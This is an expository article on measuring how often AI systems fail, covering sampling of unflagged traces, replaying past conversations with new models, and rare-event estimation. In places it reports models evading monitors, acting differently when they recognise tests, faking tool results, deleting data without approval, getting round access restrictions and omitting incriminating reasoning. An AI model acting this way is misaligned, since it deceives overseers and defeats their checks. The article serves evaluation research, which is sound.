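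The AI judge behind the check had recorded many of the problems, writing 125 notes about suspected bugs in 220 conversations. Of these, 114 described errors in the cart or in the step where customers confirm their order. But the judge's scoring form covered only the user's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of those 114 under tone of voice. The final check ignored these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the true failure rate can't be inferred from a check that reports no failures without separate human evidence. Their percentages come from one agent in generated conversations, which over-represent the errors the check handles worst.

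A second scan may not help much either. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that different monitors tend to miss the same kinds of harmful request.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they screen many people with a questionnaire and examine only those who score high. *Fetal Alcohol Spectrum Disorder Prevalence Studies in School Settings*, a review of such surveys, found that some studies assumed there were no cases among children who passed the screening, and so underestimated prevalence if the screening missed any. Others examined a random subsample of those children and adjusted their estimates. *A prevalence study of Autism Spectrum Disorder in Russia* planned such a subsample but couldn't carry it out for practical reasons, so its estimate depends on assumptions about how many cases the questionnaire misses.

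For AI traces, the evaluator needs a random sample of those the scan did not flag. In the example, the scan's flagged group contains about 2,000 failures, and the 5,000 unflagged traces she read are consistent with anywhere from zero to 60,000 more. The scan may have caught anywhere from about 3% of failures to all of them. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least half, she would need to read about 150,000 unflagged traces and find no failures, or about 1.35 million to show that it catches at least 90%.

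### Why every trace needs a chance of selection

Every trace needs some chance of being sampled, including those with very low scores. If an evaluator skips those traces altogether, their inclusion probability is zero, and no weighting can bring their failures into the total. Suppose the flagged traces contain 2,000 failures and the 99.9 million unflagged traces contain 60,000. If she reads only flagged traces, her estimate will approach 2,000 as she reads more, but the true total is 62,000.

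Shekhar and colleagues note that a financial auditor who wants complete certainty should examine transactions from the largest down and stop when the remaining ones total less than the error she will tolerate. This rule doesn't carry over to traces ranked by risk score, because a low score doesn't limit the harm a trace can do in the way that a recorded value limits a misstatement.

Giving unflagged traces a barely nonzero chance of selection removes the bias in theory but helps little in practice. Suppose the evaluator sets the probabilities so that she expects to read ten unflagged traces, each with a weight of about 10 million. Even if all ten were clean, the upper bound for the unflagged group would be about 26 million failures. She should decide how many unflagged traces she needs to read and set the probabilities to match.

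The selection also has to be random. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), which studies audits of automated fraud decisions, gives conditions for a statistical guarantee. Each decision must have the same chance of an audit, selection must be independent of the hidden errors, and auditors must choose the period they use as evidence without looking at the errors found in it. They must also set a limit beforehand on how much the error rate can change during that period, and the method can't check whether that limit is right.

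### Failures built to look ordinary

Risk scores are useful because failing traces usually differ from others in ways a classifier can detect. But an attacker who knows what the classifier looks for can word a request to evade it, and an agent that is hiding something may produce a trace that looks routine.

Suppose there are 1,000 such failures, all with low scores. If the evaluator reads the 10,000 highest-scoring traces, she will find none. Reading 5,000 from each group gives her about a 5% chance of drawing at least one, and a uniform sample of 10,000 gives her about a 10% chance. Uniform sampling is therefore the best of these three designs when the failures have low scores.

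A uniform draw is as likely to select a trace that looks ordinary as any other. But an agent that could predict which traces evaluators will read could behave well in those and badly in others. Evaluators should therefore draw the sample after the behaviour has taken place and keep the agent from influencing the draw.

A reader may not recognise a failure even in a randomly selected trace, because faked tool calls like those in the Hugging Face incident could mislead her. Evaluators should check the random sample of unflagged traces with stronger methods than the scan, such as comparing each trace with server logs that the agent could not alter. If readers recognise only one disguised failure in four, finding no failures in the example's 5,000 unflagged traces is consistent with as many as about 240,000 such failures, instead of 60,000.

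## Replaying past conversations with a new model

The designs so far draw on traces from a system already in use. A company deciding whether to release a new model has no such traces, so its evaluators often rely on prompts that people wrote or selected to provoke failures. The failure rate on those prompts can differ greatly from the rate in ordinary use, just as a day's most suspicious traces can't give the day's failure rate.

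But the company does know what people asked its previous model. Williams and colleagues replay those conversations with the new model and count the failures, a method they call *deployment simulation*.

### The procedure

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from the previous model's recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to and including the drawn message, which is called the *prefix*, and discard the rest.
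2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies with an automated system for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and calculate the share of replies that show it. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare.

If 40 of 200,000 replies contain an invented search result, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. The new model writes only one reply to each prefix, so a replay can't show how users would respond to that reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

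The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models that OpenAI deployed between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 categories of behaviour tracked, eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the rest concern dishonest or evasive conduct. GPT-5 graded every final reply, and when grading misaligned conduct, it could also read the model's reasoning. The same grader labelled both the replays and the real traffic, so its false alarms could have inflated both rates. A close match between them therefore doesn't show that either is correct.

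The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before release, on 6 March 2026. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found one error in each of the two simpler comparison forecasts. Correcting these errors made the replay method compare less favourably.

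### How good the forecasts were

The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real traffic | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
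| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast for this failure was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error across all forecasts was a factor of 1.5.

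Across the 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to reach here because some failures are a hundred times as common as others, and they tend to stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts. An evaluator who assumed that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 would have reached about 0.87.

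Williams and colleagues compared the replay forecasts with this assumption of unchanged rates in their main statistical test. For a forecast p, and K failures among N real replies, the score is

−[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test did not support the claim that replay was the better method (p = 0.66). Replay's biggest loss, on made-up facts, almost exactly cancelled its biggest win, on invented tool results. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

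Replay did better where rates changed more. When the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay's forecast was closer to it than the old rate was in 8 of 11 categories, compared with 3 of 9 where the change was smaller. Companies most need to know about large changes before release, but at that point an evaluator can see only where the forecast differs from the old rate, not which rates will actually change. For GPT-5.4, the forecast differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in 8 categories, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in 5 of them.

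Comparing the new model's simulation with a simulation of the old model can improve the forecast. For harassment, the forecast was 36.5 per 100,000, well below GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0. But a simulation of GPT-5.2 had given only 37.6, so comparing the two simulations predicted almost no change. The new model's real rate was slightly higher than GPT-5.2's, at 63.4. If simulation understates both models' rates by the same factor, the ratio between them is still correct.

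Williams and colleagues used such comparisons to predict whether each failure would become more or less common. They also made predictions from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had caused earlier models to fail. OpenAI scores these only for disallowed content, so the comparison covers nine categories over three releases. Thirteen of the 27 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the six that Challenging Prompts missed were for extremism, where every model scored zero failures on the prompts, so the scores predicted no change. Over all 27 changes, replay was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

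Replay also estimated GPT-5.4's rates better than Challenging Prompts did in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result should not be called confirmatory, because they corrected an input after seeing the outcomes.

The search for new kinds of failure has had only one real test, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The automated search would have found it in a simulation before release. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real traffic. Williams and colleagues assumed that the search would detect any failure that occurred at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations, and that there were at most ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, they could rule out new kinds with a rate above about 2.9 per 100,000. At a billion replies a day, a new kind of failure could occur 28,000 times a day and still fall below that threshold. The rule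 of three would give a tighter limit, 0.43 per 100,000, for a single known failure that the grader always detects.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use, or because people have different conversations with the new model than with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after release by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations:

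forecast / real rate = (replay on old conversations / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / real rate)

In the first ratio on the right, the model and the simulated environment stay the same, and only the conversations differ. In the second, the conversations come from the same deployment, so any difference beyond chance comes from the environment. The errors from the conversations and the environment can partly cancel.

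The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without the environment error, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from OpenAI's production system, a problem they say they have since fixed. The environment's large role is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation before release, whereas they can't collect future conversations. An evaluator can also measure the environment error in advance by replaying the old model on its own traffic and comparing the resulting rates with the real ones.

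The mix of conversations still matters. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly failure rates while each model was in use. The rates typically varied more within one deployment than between one model and the next, although the largest differences were between models. OpenAI also changed its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. If the variation comes from changing use, an evaluator should replay the most recent conversations. Williams and colleagues drew theirs from longer periods to get broader coverage, but later concluded that recent ones might have been better.

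### Replaying the work of agents

An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat because it depends on files, websites and other systems that change. One run can involve hundreds of tool calls, and an evaluator usually can't restore all of these systems to their earlier state. If she connects an unreleased model to the live systems instead, the model may do the damage she is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 runs of the coding agent Codex by OpenAI employees, drawn at random from the runs for which they had the complete state of the code. When the new model issued a command, the simulator wrote a response that the real tool might have given. The simulator could consult the original run and a database of past tool responses, run commands on a copy of the code from the time of that run, and use network services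 in read-only mode.

To test the result, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one from the same starting point and asked which was real. When the simulation was produced without the extra help, GPT-5.4 mistook it for the real run 11.6% of the time. With all of the extra help, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A run that looks real could still produce the wrong failure rates, so Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own internal traffic. Most kinds of misaligned behaviour occurred at rates similar to those in the real traffic. The simulator may be less accurate for a new model that works differently, because the original run provides less guidance once the new model departs from it.

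### When the model recognises a test

Test results can mislead if the model knows it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Suppose a model leaks a password in one of every 1,000 real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. In a million test tasks, an evaluator would expect ten leaks instead of 1,000. With ten leaks, her 95% upper bound would be 17 per million, when the true rate is 1,000 per million. OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness has already had some influence on the results of alignment tests on current models.

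Using GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues compared real traffic, replays and conventional tests in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each trace came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how others will grade or monitor its behaviour.

| | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Conventional tests |
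|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The separate copy relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of its mistakes on real traffic involved people who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork. In alignment tests, metagaming also seemed to affect what the model did. A monitor rated metagaming's influence on the model's decisions from 0 to 100. The averages were 50.5 and 72.7 for two groups of alignment tests and 0.08 for real traffic.

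The model mentioned tests somewhat less often in replays than in real traffic. A reply to a forum post by Williams and colleagues suggests that this is because tool errors can make a model suspect a test, and replays without simulated tools contain fewer such errors.

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. When a company replays old traffic with a new model, the earlier replies come from a different model, which might reveal to the new model that it is being tested. The GPT-5.4 forecasts provide a limited check, since GPT-5.4 was continuing GPT-5.2's conversations. Its reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation 2.7 times per 100,000 replies in the replay, compared with 2.2 in real use, so the change of model doesn't seem to have made it much more suspicious. Neither figure includes cases where the model recognised a test without writing so in its reasoning.

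### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to publication in return for free access. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their forecasts of failure rates differed from the real ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. They also used the WildChat results to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

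Auditors usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without that reasoning, the average error for misaligned conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. Replaying WildChat conversations produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations were older than the failure. But errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure connected with agents' work than for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. An auditor can therefore use WildChat to roughly estimate common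 chat failures, but not to estimate how a coding agent will behave.

Public conversations also let auditors compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of them with 15 models from four companies and used an OpenAI model to look for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes test scenarios, and the two rankings of those models agreed almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty, may drive both rankings. This seems more plausible than ordinary chats revealing how models behave when the stakes are high. They also warn that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. Using a different OpenAI model as the grader barely changed the order, but both graders could share that preference.

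### Use in later releases

Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's conversations to forecast how the new model would behave. It never fairly checked those forecasts, because by the time it had real traffic from GPT-5.5, it had changed the simulation too much to compare the forecast rates with the real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges this and promises to prioritise such checks in future. Without that check, the GPT-5.5 forecasts provide no evidence on whether the method works.

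For GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model in its July release, OpenAI measured the environment error beforehand by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned conduct. OpenAI forecast that Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, with disallowed sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and harmful replies about mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI called a change significant if the p-value was below 0.1, and did not correct for testing many categories. With that rule, an evaluator who tests ten categories in which nothing has changed should expect about one false finding.

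In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the move from challenging prompts towards actual traffic because, for most disallowed content, he cares more about typical performance than about what an attacker can provoke.

In replays of internal coding work, Sol took seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5, though the absolute rate stayed low. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored Sol's real internal use, which supports the forecast. The simulated runs were somewhat less convincing than in the original study, and a model asked to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 42% of the time.

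In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a replay of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misaligned behaviour than Sol. But the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from failures that the monitor missed. Astra also did better in tests of its actions, trying to get round a warning or access restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. However, a model may recognise tests like these, while a replay gives it fewer clues that it is being tested.

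### Failures that a replay cannot reach

Williams and colleagues point out that replaying a million conversations will probably not reveal a failure that occurs once in 10 million. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service that sends a billion messages a day would still produce 5,000 failures a day. Williams and colleagues suggest that evaluators could find rarer failures by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling, as in the last section.

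Weighting can't help when the failure could not have occurred in any of the old conversations. If the previous model could not make payments, few of its users will have asked it to, and even a billion replays may not be enough to estimate how often the new model would pay the wrong person. The same problem arises when users learn what a more capable model can do and start to give it longer or riskier tasks. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that the method will still work after a sudden change in what a model can do, because they come from successive models in one series.

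## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample

An evaluator who can run the model herself, rather than relying only on conversations people have already had, can make a failure more common in her experiments by a known amount and then correct for the increase. Engineers developed two techniques for this, importance sampling and multilevel splitting, and researchers have recently adapted both to language models.

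### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Most language models choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The overall failure rate therefore combines two kinds of chance:

failure rate = sum over all inputs of (chance of the input × chance of failure on that input)

Suppose a model fails once in a million conversations. One prompt in a million might make it fail every time, or every prompt might make it fail once in a million attempts. In the first case, an evaluator who keeps repeating ordinary prompts will never see the failure, but a user who finds the bad prompt can cause it at will. In the second, the evaluator can use any prompt but needs about a million replies to expect one failure.

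### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability of an input or output x under normal conditions. The evaluator draws n examples from another distribution q, called the *proposal*, under which failures are more common. If h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The ratio p/q is the *weight* of an example. It corrects for unequal sampling chances, as the weights for sampled logs do, but here the evaluator generates new behaviour.

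Suppose a failure has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under p and 1 in 10 under q, and every failing example has a weight of 0.0001. On average, 1,000 draws from q will contain 100 failures, which give an estimate of 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The standard error is about 9.5% of the estimate. Sampling from p would take about 11 million draws to reach the same precision.

Suppose the model also has a second kind of failure that she doesn't know about. It too has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under p, but only 1 in 10 million under q, so its weight is 100. In 9,999 out of 10,000 experiments, her 1,000 draws will not include it. She will report about 1 in 100,000, half the true rate, with the same small standard error as before. In the remaining experiment, a single draw adds 100/1,000 to the estimate, so she will report a failure rate of about 10%, roughly 5,000 times too high.

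She can limit the damage by drawing a tenth of her examples from p itself. No weight can then exceed 10, because q gives every example at least a tenth of its normal probability. But she would still see the second failure in only about one in 900 experiments of 1,000 draws each. The cap prevents absurdly high estimates but does little to help her find failures that the proposal makes rare.

Long outputs make the weights harder to control, because the weight of a whole output is the product of the weights of its tokens. If the proposal gives each of 1,000 tokens 1% more probability than the original model does, the output's weight is about 1/21,000, and agent runs can be far longer than 1,000 tokens.

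### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. It requires a measure that rises as the system gets closer to failure. Au and Beck published a version called *subset simulation* in 2001 for estimating small failure probabilities in engineering.

Take a model that sometimes fails to stop writing, and suppose one prompt in 100,000 produces a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. Very few prompts do this, but more of them produce replies of 500 tokens, and some of those produce replies of 1,000. With invented thresholds, the stages might be:

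| Stage | Reply length reached | Share of the previous group | Share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 tokens | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1,000 tokens | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 2,500 tokens | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 8,000 tokens | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 20,000 tokens | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |

The product of the five shares is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. To estimate them, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

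1. She draws 1,000 prompts at random and measures the replies.
2. She keeps the 100 prompts with the longest replies. The shortest of those replies sets the threshold for the stage.
3. She makes small random changes to the 100 prompts until she has 1,000 again. She rejects any change that takes the reply below the threshold, and counts the old prompt once more instead. She also rejects some changes that lead to less likely prompts, so that the group remains a fair sample of all prompts above the threshold.
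4. She repeats the second and third steps until at least 100 of the 1,000 replies reach 20,000 tokens.

The first group uses 1,000 runs of the model and each of the next four uses 900, for a total of 4,600. The same number of runs on random prompts would have had less than a 5% chance of producing even one failure.

If the 1,000 prompts in each group were independent, the standard error would be about 21% of the estimate, and direct sampling would need 2.2 million prompts to match that precision. But prompts in the later groups descend from the same 100 ancestors, so they resemble each other. If each later group had an effective sample size of 200, the standard error would be about 43% of the estimate.

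### Low-probability estimation

Work on rare inputs to language models largely starts from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which defined the problem of *low-probability estimation*. Given a model and an exactly specified distribution of inputs, the task is to estimate the probability that the output has some yes-or-no property when random sampling is too slow to find an example. The *reference distribution* is the distribution of inputs for which a failure probability is stated.

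Wu and Hilton studied small models with one to four layers. Their harmless stand-in for a failure was the model choosing one particular token as the next token. The model always output its top choice, so all the randomness came from the input. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and they compared the resulting estimates with the frequencies measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs.

One group of methods applies importance sampling to the inputs. These methods search for inputs that raise the target token's score, sample more often near them, and weight the results to correct for this. The other group extrapolates from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. *Quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD), for example, splits each recorded activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then recombines the parts from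 different inputs as if they were independent, so 1,000 inputs yield a million artificial activations. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did best and that both groups beat random sampling.

That ranking depended on a correction for estimates of zero. Importance sampling returns zero when it finds no input that produces the target, and the error measure Wu and Hilton used is infinite for such an estimate. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that an evaluator would not have those probabilities, since they are what she is trying to estimate.

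Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without the adjustment. They used 256 target tokens for each of eight input distributions, and the tokens' true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

They also introduced a splitting method that sets its thresholds on the gap between the target token's score and the highest competing score. This gap rises gradually towards zero and then above it, whereas the model either outputs the target token or does not. The method makes small changes to the activations in the model's last layer instead of to the text, because activations can change smoothly but text can only change by swapping one word for another.

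Splitting had lower error than QLD on all three model sizes under a measure that penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator who fears missing a catastrophe more than raising a false alarm might reasonably choose QLD.

Neither method was precise for individual tokens. Across the methods, the typical spread of errors between tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or factors of roughly 4 to 1,300. The benchmark was also uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the benchmark's estimate of its probability has a standard error of nearly 50%.

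The splitting method also requires assuming a shape for the distribution of activations. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails, and they warn that an extreme activation may not correspond to any possible text. They describe the method as a way to estimate risk, not as formal safety certification. Their inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, and they have not tested the method on modern large models.

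### Splitting with prompts and replies

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applies subset simulation to much larger models, using only prompts and replies. Its system, RARETRAP, builds each prompt from 200 random numbers so that it can make small changes to the prompt. It uses a fixed formula to turn the numbers into 40 points in the space where a small "surrogate" model represents tokens, then replaces each point with the nearest token. A small change to the numbers gives the same prompt or a similar one, and the formula fixes the probability of every possible prompt.

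Eshra and colleagues measured two failures, replies of at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition. They scored repetition by the share of short word sequences in a reply that were distinct. RARETRAP begins with 200 prompts. If at least 20 of them cause the failure, it reports the fraction that did and stops. Otherwise it extends the group to 1,000 prompts and starts splitting, with 900 new prompts per stage.

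RARETRAP was tested on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two that companies offer only as a service, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reported minimum of 200 evaluations applies only to common failures. In 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts caused the failure, so RARETRAP did no splitting. Phi-4-reasoning ran past 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts.

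The other tests took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations. The lowest published estimate for the two commercial models was 23 per 100,000, for Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort with a lower threshold of 6,000 tokens. An evaluator would expect fewer than one such reply from 3,700 random prompts and would need about 43,000 to expect ten. The reduction in evaluations is useful, but this failure is still thousands of times more common than one in 10 million.

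Eshra and colleagues checked RARETRAP's accuracy by running it five times on each of four combinations of model, prompt distribution and failure, and comparing the results with direct counting. In all four cases, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct counting. They make no claim about accuracy for failures rarer than those they checked.

The open-weight models always gave the same reply to a given prompt, but the commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, did not, so their estimates combine rare prompts with rare replies. The Sonnet estimate also describes the model together with its provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the random prompts. By the fourth stage the filter blocked only about 30%, because splitting had favoured prompts that got through.

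### Rare replies to one request

For rare outputs, the evaluator holds the input fixed and estimates how often the model gives a bad reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, began by sending 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without trying to trick them. An AI judge scored the replies. The table compares 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request with the single reply produced by always choosing the most likely next token.

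| Model | Requests with a harmful top-choice reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

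Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 replies every time. Their proposal distribution was an unsafe version of the same model, made by *activation steering*. They took the average difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, and added a multiple of it to the activations as the model wrote. This made harmful replies much more common.

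An unsafe model that differs too much from the original gives very uneven weights, so they keep the two models close by blending their probabilities at every token. They may also switch to the original model after the first few tokens. Later tokens are then sampled with the original model's own probabilities, so they don't change the weight. They choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point on a tenth of the requests, and use the same settings for the rest.

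The resulting estimates matched those from direct counting while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. At the upper end, the method used 500 replies instead of 10,000 to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also did at least as well as direct sampling in tests for flattery and made-up facts that used ordinary but leading questions, and its gains were larger where the failure was rarer.

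However, direct counting is a weak check at these rates. If a request produces one harmful reply in 10,000, the 95% interval for its probability runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 10,000. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no harmful replies when they plotted the two sets of estimates against each other. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 therefore appears in the plot only if it produced a harmful reply, and direct counting then puts its probability at least ten times too high. Some of the published estimates are far lower, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. An evaluator would have to draw about 200 billion replies to that request to expect one harmful reply.

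The method requires access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering. They suggest it could extend to longer conversations, but the importance weights would then multiply across all the turns.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, instead mix an unsafe version of the model with the original in varying proportions, measure how often each mixture complies with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the original model. In their data, once the compliance rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as the original model's share increased. For example, if a mixture with 60% of the original model complies 10% of the time, and one with 70% complies 1% of the time, extending the line would give an estimated rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original model.

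Such a line can be very sensitive to chance. With 100 replies per mixture, the evaluator would expect one compliant reply at 70%. If she got two, the line would end at 16 in 100,000. Pernice and Aranguri reduce this problem by measuring more mixtures, in steps of 5%.

They tested the method on requests that the model Qwen 3 4B never complied with in 100 attempts. The task was to distinguish those it complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from the rest. Their method did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and better than importance sampling. But they scored it by AUROC, which depends only on how the method ranks the requests, so a method that made every probability 1,000 times too high would get the same score. Their version of importance sampling also left out the adjustments that Angell and colleagues make to bring the unsafe model closer to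 the original.

Splitting can work on replies too. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) tests a related method, which copies promising partial replies and divides their weight among the copies. For one prompt, direct counting gave a probability of 9.1 per 100,000. The method gave 8.0, with a spread of 1.3, when its measure of progress came from the model's fourth layer, but 12.4, with a spread of 25.7, when the measure came from the third layer. A poor choice of measure can therefore make the estimate useless.

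### What the probability refers to

A very small probability from one of these methods predicts how often the failure will happen in use only if the reference distribution resembles what users type. The table shows RARETRAP's estimates of how often a model's reply reaches 20,000 tokens, for two sets of prompts. RARETRAP built one set from each model's own representation of tokens and the other from that of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B.

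| Model tested | Prompts built from the model itself | Prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.82% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.91% | 9.04% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39% | 1.63% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

In the second column, all the models received prompts from the same distribution, so the differences between them are meaningful for that distribution. Nemotron appears about ten times better than Mistral there. It appears 29 times worse in the first column, but that comparison isn't fair because each model received different prompts. Even in the second column, the estimates depend on prompt length. For Qwen3-14B, the estimate fell from about 1% with 20-token prompts to 0.09% with 80-token ones.

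Eshra and colleagues state that their probabilities do not estimate how common failures are in deployment. RARETRAP picks tokens by their position in a mathematical space, so its prompts may not make sense, and few services could operate if a filter blocked 73% of their users' prompts. The estimates are better suited to comparing models, or to checking whether a fix has made a failure less common under the same conditions.

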